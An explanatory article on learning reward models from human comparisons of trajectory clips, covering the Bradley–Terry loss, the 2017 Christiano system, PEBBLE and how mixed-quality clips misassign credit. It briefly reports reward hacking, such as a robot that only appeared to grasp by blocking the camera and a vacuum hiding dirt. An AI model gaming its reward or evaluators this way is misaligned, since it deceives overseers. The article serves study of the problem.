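# Learning Reward Models from Human Comparisons of Trajectory Segments, and the Problem of Mixed-Quality Segments

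## Trajectory segments, preference comparisons and mixed quality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A programmer usually writes the rule that computes this reward, but in preference-based reinforcement learning the rule is learned from human judgements. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign a number to each step of behaviour so that the total for each clip predicts which clip people pick. The agent then trains on those numbers. Researchers have applied this approach to simulated robots, video games and the fine-tuning of large language models.

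People compare whole segments, but the reward model must assign a reward to each step within them. This mismatch has little effect if one segment is good throughout and the other is bad throughout. It starts to matter when both segments contain good and bad behaviour and the bad parts differ.

A robot arm learning to move a cup from a table to a shelf receives an observation (a camera image, the angles of its joints) many times a second and sends out an action (a command to its motors) each time. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from what the robot observes. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sequence of observations and actions in it is a trajectory. The reward assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the sum over the trajectory. A segment, or clip, is a short run of $k$ consecutive observation–action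 pairs from a trajectory, which a person sees as a video. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method of learning rewards from comparisons of segments its current form, using clips of one to two seconds.

### Why people judge behaviour instead of writing the reward

The cup robot's reward is hard to write by hand. A simple reward would be one point for a cup on the shelf, but an untrained arm moves almost at random and may never earn the point, so it gets no hint of what to do. The programmer therefore adds smaller rewards for approaching the cup and gripping it, and a penalty for hitting things. There is no obvious way to choose how large the penalty for a toppled bottle should be relative to the reward for a placed cup, and the arm's behaviour may depend heavily on the number.

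Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, name four such problems. An agent may maximise the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt can cover the dirt up. The reward also has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and the two are hard to balance. Some events, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one. When several goals compete, the designer may not know how much of one to give up for another.

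Yet people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can tell a clean table from a dirty one, but hardly anyone could write a function of a robot's sensor readings that does the same. A person could instead demonstrate the task for the robot to imitate, but this fails when the person cannot perform the task either, for instance because the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but still gives useful feedback. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, order the options from most to least expertise required: giving every state a reward, demonstrating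 a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts.

Comparing segments is easier than scoring them because a rater who gives scores has to keep to the same scale throughout. Someone who gives a clean reach six out of ten in the first hour has to remember in the third hour what a six looked like, while a comparison requires only the two clips on the screen. Christiano and colleagues give this as their main reason for using comparisons. They found consistent comparisons much easier to get from people than consistent scores, though they report this as experience and not as a measured result. They did test how well a reward model could be fitted to each kind of feedback, using a program that gave each segment's true total reward as its score. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari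 games, neither was consistently better.

Wirth and colleagues distinguish comparisons between actions, between states and between trajectories. Comparing two actions in the same state identifies exactly which action is at fault, but the person has to foresee where each action leads in the long run. Comparing two trajectories demands the least of the person, who can see the outcomes, but the algorithm must then work out which states or actions the person was reacting to. Researchers have mostly chosen to make the person's task easier, and much of the trouble with mixed-quality segments follows from that choice.

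### From linear models to neural networks

Learning from pairs of trajectories predates the neural-network version by several years. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tested it on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. They were interested in swarm robotics, and their later paper *APRIL* (2012) explains why swarms call for rankings. A swarm's goal is defined only for the whole group, so an expert cannot write a reward for an individual robot or show it what to do, but can still watch and rank demonstrations. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks the new demonstration against the best so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and searches for a better policy.

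That model was linear. A clustering algorithm sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into groups, and a list $\mathbf{u}$ of the fraction of time the robot spent in each group stood for the trajectory. Its utility was

$$J(\mathbf{u}) = \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u} \rangle,$$

with one weight in $\mathbf{w}$ per group, chosen so that the demonstrations the expert preferred came out ahead. Later writers, Christiano and colleagues among them, describe the features of this period as hand-coded. That is not quite right for *APRIL*, where the groups formed automatically, but the representation was still a short list of numbers. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small benchmark problems. Since the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ are time fractions, $J$ is just an average over time steps of the weight of whichever group the robot is in. So this early model already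 had to turn a verdict on a whole trajectory into values for its moments.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also from 2012, replaced long demonstrations with short snippets. The snippets were ten steps long in most tests and 300 in a bicycle simulator, where 300 steps covered only a few seconds of riding. Both snippets in a pair began in the same state. The model assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and preferred the snippet closer to what that policy would have done, with closeness measured at each step as the distance between states plus the distance between actions. The policies were simple functions of state features, and the experts were programs that knew the target policy.

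Each approach has drawbacks. Akrour and colleagues (2014) concede that long demonstrations raise the chance of ranking errors, and object that Wilson's snippets require knowing beforehand which starting states are worth looking at. Wirth and colleagues add that a plain distance between states means little for high-dimensional states such as camera images.

The 2017 system kept the short clips but replaced the linear model with a deep neural network, the first in this line of work according to Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. It needed no hand-built features for its Atari games, and real people judged the clips. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human time, mostly because the clips were short. They also no longer required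 the compared clips to start from the same state. Wirth and colleagues wrote in the same year that they knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting states in practice. The difficulty is that a person may prefer a clip because of the situation it began in rather than what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this complication and report that their algorithm coped with it.

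### Two flawed clips

Suppose the cup robot has produced two clips that start from the same scene, so the starting scene cannot explain anyone's preference between them. In clip A, the arm reaches for the cup cleanly and then drops it. In clip B, the arm knocks over a bottle and then places the cup correctly. Both are mixed-quality segments, meaning that each contains both good and bad behaviour, and a person comparing them has to decide which is better.

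The person comparing two segments may not know which is better. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had twelve people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm putting cans into bins, then interviewed them about how they had decided. Several had trouble settling on criteria because they knew too little about what the robot could do. One at first thought the robot must never knock the can over, since it probably couldn't pick it up again. After seeing the robot pick up a fallen can, he gave that rule less weight. He might well have judged the same pair differently early and late in his session, without being careless. Clear criteria can also conflict, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of two driving clips, one more comfortable and the other faster.

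Suppose instead that the person confidently picks clip B. Perhaps the cup's arrival decided it, or a dropped cup seemed worse than a fallen bottle, or the person didn't notice the bottle. The recorded answer is the same in every case, and it doesn't indicate that the placing should be rewarded and the collision penalised. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a judgement of the whole. Shorter clips make the problem easier, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes in explaining the drawback of comparing full trajectories. Newer methods have not eliminated it. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that existing methods still fit their estimates to judgements of whole segments or trajectories but then use them one step at a time, and that this mismatch severely degrades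 credit assignment.

The reward model also usually assumes that people choose between clips by partial return, the sum of rewards within the clip, and ignore what comes before and after. This may be false. Clip A ends with a dropped cup and clip B with the job done, so a viewer who thinks about what happens next could prefer B even if the two clips had the same partial return. *SP3O* (2026) makes the general point that when partial returns are equal, people may still decide by the value of the last state and action. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed scoring a clip instead by its regret, which is how much expected reward its actions lose compared with acting optimally. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, differences in regret predict people's answers better than differences in summed reward. The two accounts agree for full trajectories that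 begin and end in the same state, provided that the environment has no randomness. The choice of account matters for clips because they end wherever the cut falls.

These difficulties need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because they all show up as a reward model that has learned the wrong thing. A better labelling screen might make it easy to choose between A and B without revealing the reason for the choice. A correct theory of how people choose would not help someone who cannot decide.

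### Pairs that are alike and pairs with offsetting flaws

Two clips can have similar overall merit because they are nearly identical, as when the arm makes the same clean reach twice, a centimetre further to the left the second time. In a pair with offsetting flaws, as A and B may be, different good and bad parts add up to similar totals. The standard Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish these cases. It makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the difference between the two clips' total scores, so it predicts a near fifty-fifty choice for both pairs.

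People do seem to treat them differently, though the best evidence comes from economics. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the ease of comparing options $x$ and $y$ rises with

$$\frac{|v_x - v_y|}{d(x,y)},$$

the difference in their value divided by how dissimilar they are. For a given difference in value, then, similar options are *easier* to compare. A phone plan at \$11 a month and \$3.45 per gigabyte is plainly better, for almost any user, than one at \$10.95 and \$4.45. Put the latter against a plan at \$32 and \$1.60, and the customer has to start weighing one fee against the other. In their experiments people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on repeats of the same problem when its trade-offs were most complex than when they were least so, and nearness to indifference could not fully account for the effect.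 The choices concerned goods, lotteries and delayed payments, with every attribute written out. Video adds an obstacle that a price list lacks, because a viewer can miss a small difference between two similar clips altogether.

Robot-learning researchers have mostly focused on pairs of similar segments. Wilson and colleagues chose queries whose segments differed substantially, reasoning that similar ones are hard to judge and invite errors. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines an ambiguous query as one whose segments are too similar to compare. Its method learns a map that places pairs labelled ambiguous close together and clearly distinguishable pairs far apart, then favours queries about distant pairs. If a labeller cannot choose between A and B because their flaws offset each other, training pulls the two segments together on the map, although they show quite different events.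 That is defensible in a map meant to sort segments by overall performance, but it also steers later queries away from comparisons like this one, where there are two large events to learn about rather than a centimetre's difference in a reach.

The answer options in the 2017 system come closer to making this distinction. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case they left the pair out. But a person who can't decide between the dropped cup and the fallen bottle could reasonably give either answer. Marking them equal trains the reward model to give both clips the same total reward, while marking them impossible to compare adds no training data.

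Many experiments avoid human hesitation by using a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons from a known reward function. The noisy teacher in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) adds up the rewards in each clip, giving later steps more weight, and answers "equal" whenever the two totals differ by less than a threshold. It gives that answer both when the clips are nearly identical and when they have different flaws that offset each other, so good results with such a teacher don't show how a method would perform with a person who cannot decide between two clips.

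## Fitting a reward network to human choices

How much a reward model can learn from the dropped cup and the fallen bottle depends on what the system records when a person answers and how it fits the network to that record. Most later systems do both as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

### Three processes running at once

The 2017 system trains two neural networks side by side, the policy $\pi$ and the reward model $\hat{r}$. Three processes connect them:

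1. The policy acts in the environment, and the reward model gives each step a number. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these numbers.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons that people have made so far.

These processes run at the same time. The agent keeps training while a person compares two clips, and each new answer changes the reward model when the policy is already partway through learning. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which work fairly well when the reward changes. On the simulated robots they also had to adjust a bonus for varied actions, because a policy that has stopped exploring may never try the behaviour that the revised reward model scores highly.

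Raters made comparisons less often as training went on. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and the first 500 Atari comparisons, showed an untrained network moving more or less at random. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips of clumsy play would not outweigh the new ones.

### What the system stores

Each answer except "can't tell" becomes a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the segments and $\mu$ is a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, that add up to one. The weights are 1 and 0 if the person prefers the first segment, and ½ and ½ for a tie.

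The instructions to raters affected which of these answers a mixed-quality pair would get. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to judge only events they had seen. Raters were to call a tie when the clips looked about the same, and to answer "can't tell" when they didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. The instructions for Atari said to use "can't tell" as little as possible. Under these rules, the dropped cup and the fallen bottle are not a tie, because they look nothing alike, so a rater trying to avoid "can't tell" would have had to pick one.

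### The choice probability and the loss

To fit the network, the system turns its step-by-step numbers into a prediction about the person's choice. Write $\hat{R}^1 = \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)$ for the predicted partial return of the first segment, where $o^1_t$ and $a^1_t$ are the observation and action at its step $t$, and $\hat{R}^2$ for that of the second. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

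$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat{R}^1}{\exp \hat{R}^1 + \exp \hat{R}^2} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(\hat{R}^1 - \hat{R}^2)\big)}.$$

The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1. The exponentials make both scores positive, and dividing by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second form depends only on the difference between the totals. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other. Every step in the sum has the same weight, so an event counts equally whether it comes at the start or the end of the segment.

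Training looks for the reward model that makes the stored answers most probable. It minimises the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\!\!\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of stored triples. For a clear choice, one of the two terms vanishes and the other is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer.

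For the cup robot, suppose the reward model currently gives +2 for the clean reach, −3 for the drop, −2 for hitting the bottle, +3 for placing the cup and zero for everything else. Clip A totals −1 and clip B totals +1, so the predicted probability of choosing B is about 0.88. This pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the person picks B and 2.13 if they pick A. A tie adds 1.13, which training could reduce to 0.69 by making the two totals equal. If hitting the bottle earned +3 and placing the cup earned −2 instead, clip B would still total +1 and the loss would be the same.

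A sum can still express some preferences about mixed clips. In a task called Reacher, an arm must hold its tip close to a target. Raters were instructed to prefer a clip that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout over one that was near the target for a while and far from it for a while. If the two clips have the same average distance, a reward of minus the squared distance would reproduce this ranking, while minus the distance would score them equally. For example, under the squared reward, an arm that spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 averages −2 per step, against −1 for an arm that stays at distance 1. A rule about the order of events would be harder to fit, because a sum ignores order.

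### Why a constant changes nothing

Add the same constant $c$ to the reward of every step, and the total of a $k$-step segment rises by $kc$. If both segments have $k$ steps, then

$$(\hat{R}^1 + kc) - (\hat{R}^2 + kc) = \hat{R}^1 - \hat{R}^2,$$

so every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the loss. However many equal-length clips people compare, their answers cannot determine where zero lies. If the segments had different lengths $k_1$ and $k_2$, a term $c(k_1 - k_2)$ would remain and the constant would matter. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, compares only segments of equal length.

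The reward model therefore cannot learn from comparisons alone whether a clip is good in absolute terms. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) make the related point that a person who sees two poor clips can at best call them equal and cannot report that both are poor.

The constant can also affect the policy if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. An extra +1 per step rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and an extra −1 rewards it for ending the episode quickly. Christiano and colleagues made all episodes the same length, but for a different reason. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal before anyone has compared any segments. Fixed lengths also prevent the constant from affecting the policy, since every policy then gains the same amount from it.

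The human answers do constrain the scale of the rewards to some extent, because doubling every reward makes the predictions more confident. But doubling doesn't change which clip or policy ranks higher. The 2017 system therefore shifts and rescales the reward model's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them. On Atari, this let the team keep the learning settings that already worked with the real game reward.

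### Precautions against overfitting and wrong answers

A neural network can fit a few hundred human choices perfectly and still give useless rewards for new clips. Christiano and colleagues added several precautions after early experiments suggested they helped.

The system trains an ensemble of reward models, usually three. Each learns from its own random sample of the triples, drawn with replacement, so some triples appear twice and others not at all. The system normalises each network's output separately before averaging the results, so that the network with the largest outputs doesn't dominate the average. It also uses disagreement among the networks to choose which pairs to show next.

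Each network also has a validation set, the fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the answers that it does not train on. A network that predicts its training answers much better than these held-out ones has memorised them instead of learning a general pattern. The usual remedy is $\ell_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler functions. The system keeps adjusting the penalty's strength so that the loss on the held-out answers stays 10% to 50% higher than the loss on the training answers. For some tasks, the team added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

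The last precaution concerns careless answers. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a person picks the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the choice is. The 2017 system therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to

$$0.9\,\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + 0.05.$$

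If the predicted totals differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the plain formula adds about 10 to the loss. The adjusted formula adds about 3, so a single mistake distorts the network much less. But the adjusted formula makes the same allowance for error on every pair, so it accounts for accidental choices but not for the extra difficulty of choosing between two clips with different flaws.

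### Results with human answers

The team mostly tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its final performance. They compared three sources of reward: answers from people, synthetic answers from a scripted teacher that always picked the clip with the higher true total, and the true reward itself. To keep the comparison fair, they blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also removed a penalty for large joint torques from the robot tasks, because a person watching a video can't see torque.

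The raters were mostly contractors, who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers came close to the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. This was probably because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful for learning to walk.

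Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives positive rewards to whatever usually comes before a high reward, which makes the task easier to learn. If so, a reward model that credits the wrong steps can still be useful, or even more useful than an accurate one.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed. Human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as synthetic training that used 40% fewer answers. On the driving game Enduro, human answers led to better play than the true reward did. The game rewards overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration, but raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. On Qbert the agent never got past the first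 level with human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In *Learning through human feedback*, a summary for general readers, team members Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the system failed to work at all on games like Qbert and Breakout.

Each human curve comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Training on a learned reward was also less stable than training on the true one, so a gap between human and synthetic answers on any one task could easily be due to chance. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers instead of a contractor. The results are good evidence that the method can work with real people, but much weaker evidence about how human answers compare with synthetic ones.

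The method is most useful where no reward function exists. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. A reward function that a researcher spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. OpenAI also reports that a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reward model had learned from people who misjudged depth, and the team fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

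### Asking only at the start

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using synthetic answers. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The early clips show how a poor player behaves. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that those clips don't cover, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that it can then predict too high a reward, and the agent learns to seek out those situations. The Pong reward model had captured only part of the goal. If people had kept comparing clips, they would have seen the endless rallies and could have preferred a clip in which the agent won a point.

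This matters for mixed-quality segments because a reward model can assign reward to the wrong moment in a clip and still fit the human choices it was trained on. The mistake may appear only once the policy starts to exploit it, and new comparisons can correct it only if people see the resulting behaviour.

### Choices compared with numerical scores

Comparisons beat numerical scores on the 2017 robot tasks but not consistently on Atari. For Atari, the team had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, so the network never had to predict very large and very small numbers together. This would not work for the robot tasks, where the size of the reward matters.

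Scores have done better in more recent experiments. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including comparisons, ratings from one to ten, demonstrations and corrections. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. However, the study excluded comparisons between segments with very similar total rewards, which removed pairs with offsetting flaws as well as pairs that were nearly alike.

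Metz and colleagues also found that the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. In a humanoid walking task, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true reward. In the Ant task, the correlation was high, but agents still fell short of expert performance.

Kharyal and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of the ratings. Their method takes one clip from each rating class, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and trains the network so that the predicted totals follow the same order. They used simulated feedback on six robot tasks to compare it with four alternatives, three of which used comparisons. Their method learned significantly faster than every alternative on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four.

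They then collected ratings from eight people, who used 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Nobody in that study also compared clips, so it doesn't test the original argument that people are more consistent when they compare. A rating, like a choice, covers the whole clip, and the network still has to divide it among the steps.

### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, kept the formula and the loss but changed how the agent gathers and reuses experience so that it would need fewer human answers and less practice.

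The first change is unsupervised pretraining. An untrained agent moves at random, so its early clips show little variety and a person can't convey much by choosing between them. Before asking anyone questions, *PEBBLE* rewards the agent for reaching as wide a range of states as possible, so that the clips show behaviour worth comparing when the questions begin.

The second change is to relabel old experience. The 2017 policy algorithms were on-policy: they learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard it. *PEBBLE* uses an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. This needs less practice, but each stored step keeps the reward that the reward model gave it at the time, so after a few updates the buffer would mix rewards from several versions of the model. *PEBBLE* therefore recalculates the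 reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. A new batch of answers can thus change the rewards of many old steps that nobody watched, so corrections and mistakes spread equally fast.

*B-Pref* compared *PEBBLE* with an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. *PEBBLE* did better in most cases, by a wide margin on the arm tasks. Both methods had pretraining, so *PEBBLE*'s advantage must have come from its off-policy algorithm with relabelled experience. Scripted teachers gave all the answers. On a difficult four-legged walking task, teachers that could call two clips equal or skip a pair were more useful than a teacher that always picked the clip with the higher total reward. Both methods often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers.

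### The usual pipeline now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still follow this pattern closely. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical version for simulated robot arms. Every 5,000 steps, the system draws 50 pairs of segments and a scripted teacher labels them. Three small networks then fit the Bradley–Terry loss to the stored triples, the system relabels the replay buffer, and SAC continues training the policy. The paper's contribution is to start from a rough reward, such as the distance between gripper and object, and have the networks learn only a correction to it.

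The formula that Cao and colleagues use makes no allowance for random answers. In one of their tests, pressing a button with a robot arm, a standard comparison-based method succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong and 2.3% of the time when 15% were wrong. An agent with the true reward always succeeded. The 2017 allowance might not have helped, though. *B-Pref* tried a related correction, label smoothing, which softens every recorded choice a little, and found it ineffective.

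The reward model has changed little since 2017. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses the 2017 design, a network that scores each step from the current state and action alone, and calls it standard. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses ten networks instead of three, but each has two layers of 64 units, as the 2017 robot reward models did. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same summed rewards and cross-entropy loss. Some versions divide the difference between the two segments' total rewards by a temperature, which sets how sharply the predicted choice responds to that difference.

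Methods differ more in where the data and the answers come from. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes an offline version, in which the trajectories and comparisons are fixed from the start. The system fits a reward model, uses it to label every stored step and trains a policy without further contact with the environment. This saves the effort of new practice, but the system cannot collect comparisons of new behaviour, and that same limitation caused the failure on Pong.

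Other papers collect preferences from an AI model instead of a person. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) uses a language model. It relabels the whole replay buffer after each update, as *PEBBLE* does. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to judge scenes from a robot arm's attempts, in pairs or in larger groups.

Tests with people remain fairly uncommon. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with anyone other than their authors. Cao and colleagues tested their method with five volunteers, who answered 400 questions about a robot arm opening a window, and it learned faster than *PEBBLE*. But the screen displayed each clip's cumulative reward above the video as a rough guide, and the researchers asked the volunteers to avoid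 ties. A volunteer who was torn between two flawed clips could have relied on the displayed reward.

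## What one choice teaches the network about each step

The stored answer to a comparison does not include the person's reason, but training on the loss from "Fitting a reward network to human choices" still changes the predicted reward of every step in both clips. Differentiating the loss gives the size and direction of each change. Uncited calculations in this section are original but need only standard algebra.

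### An equal push for every step

Suppose a person prefers segment 1. Let $\Delta = \hat{R}^1 - \hat{R}^2$ be the difference between the predicted partial returns, and let $P = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$ be the probability that the model gave to this choice. The pair adds $L = -\log P$ to the loss. The slope of the logistic function is $P(1-P)$, so

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\frac{1}{P}\,P(1-P) = -(1-P).$$

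Each step's predicted reward enters $\Delta$ once, with a plus sign if the step belongs to the chosen segment and a minus sign if it belongs to the rejected one. Therefore, for every step $t$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{r}^1_t} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{r}^2_t} = +(1-P).$$

Gradient descent moves each predicted reward against its gradient, by a distance that depends on the learning rate. It therefore raises the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip and lowers that of every step in the rejected clip, all by the same amount, which is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the choice. The right-hand sides don't contain $t$, so the step that decided the person's choice is adjusted by as much as a step the person never noticed.

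The push is equal for every step because the choice formula adds up the steps' predicted rewards without weighting them. Christiano and colleagues say that discounting, which weights steps by when they occur, would also have been reasonable. The push would then depend on a step's position in the clip, but still not on what happened there.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same weight, $1-P$, for whole responses from a language model. The weight is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 when the model was confident that the person would choose the other option, so the paper's description of it as largest when the scores are similar isn't quite right. The 2017 system behaves differently because it allows for random answers. Differentiating its adjusted formula gives a weight that peaks at about 0.63, when the model gave the choice a probability of 19%,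 and falls towards zero for choices to which the model gave a probability near zero, so training corrects the model slowly when it is confidently wrong.

A real network has no separate dial for each step. Its weights $\theta$ are shared by all steps, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-P)\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta\, \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta\, \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)\Big).$$

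When the network represents steps similarly, their predicted rewards rise and fall together. If similar steps occur in both clips, the updates from those steps cancel. So the network can learn about individual steps, but only from which kinds of step appear more often in chosen clips than in rejected ones.

### The cup robot, one update at a time

In the cup example, which compares two mixed-quality clips, each event can be treated as a single step with its own adjustable reward. If the true rewards are +2 for the clean reach, −3 for the drop, −2 for the knocked bottle and +2 for the correct placing, then clip A (reach, drop) totals −1 and clip B (bottle, placing) totals 0. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they pick B with probability 0.73.

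The reward model starts by assigning every step a reward of zero, so it gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Suppose the person picks B and the learning rate is 1. The rewards for knocking over the bottle and for the placing both rise by 0.5, and the rewards for the reach and the drop both fall by 0.5. Two of these four changes are wrong, because the model now rewards knocking over the bottle and penalises a clean reach. The person made no mistake, and may have strongly disliked the fallen bottle.

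In a new clip, C, the arm reaches cleanly and places the cup correctly. A person compares it with B and picks C. Under the current rewards C totals 0 and B totals 1, so the model gave this choice a probability of only 0.27, and the push is 0.73. The reach rises to +0.23 and the bottle falls to −0.23, so every reward now has the correct sign. The placing occurs in both clips, so its two pushes cancel and it stays at +0.5. The drop occurs in neither clip and stays at −0.5.

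| Event | True reward | After B beats A | After C then beats B | Unlimited answers on A and B only | Unlimited answers on all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reach | +2 | −0.5 | +0.23 | −0.25 | +2 |
| Drop | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −2.5 |
| Knocked bottle | −2 | +0.5 | −0.23 | +0.25 | −2 |
| Correct placing | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +2.5 |

The quick repair was partly luck. In 27% of cases, the person would have picked A first, which raises the reach and the drop and lowers the other two. Choosing C over B then leaves the drop at +0.5 and the placing at −0.5. Both values are wrong, because that comparison provides no information about either step. A third answer, C over A, would correct them.

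### When more comparisons repair the error

The last two columns of the table show the rewards that training reaches with unlimited answers. If people compare only A and B, the rewards end up at plus or minus 0.25. These values predict the 73% preference for B perfectly, but two have the wrong sign, and more answers about that pair won't change them. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, describe this as the usual result of insufficient feedback, in which training picks more or less arbitrarily among the many reward functions that fit the answers.

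With all three pairs, the network learns rewards with the right signs and nearly the right sizes. Even then, the answers determine only that the reach is worth 4 more than the knocked bottle and that the placing is worth 5 more than the drop. Every clip contains either the reach or the knocked bottle, and either the placing or the drop, but never both events from the same couple. Adding 10 to the rewards for both the reach and the knocked bottle would therefore not change any prediction. The signs are right because training started from zero and nothing pushed both rewards in a couple in the same direction. A network that started from other values could fit the same answers with different signs.

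Another clip, in which the arm reaches cleanly and then holds still, would settle more. Comparing it with C isolates the value of placing relative to holding still, and comparing it with A does the same for the drop. In general, an event's value becomes clear when two clips differ only in that event, or when adding and subtracting several comparisons isolates it.

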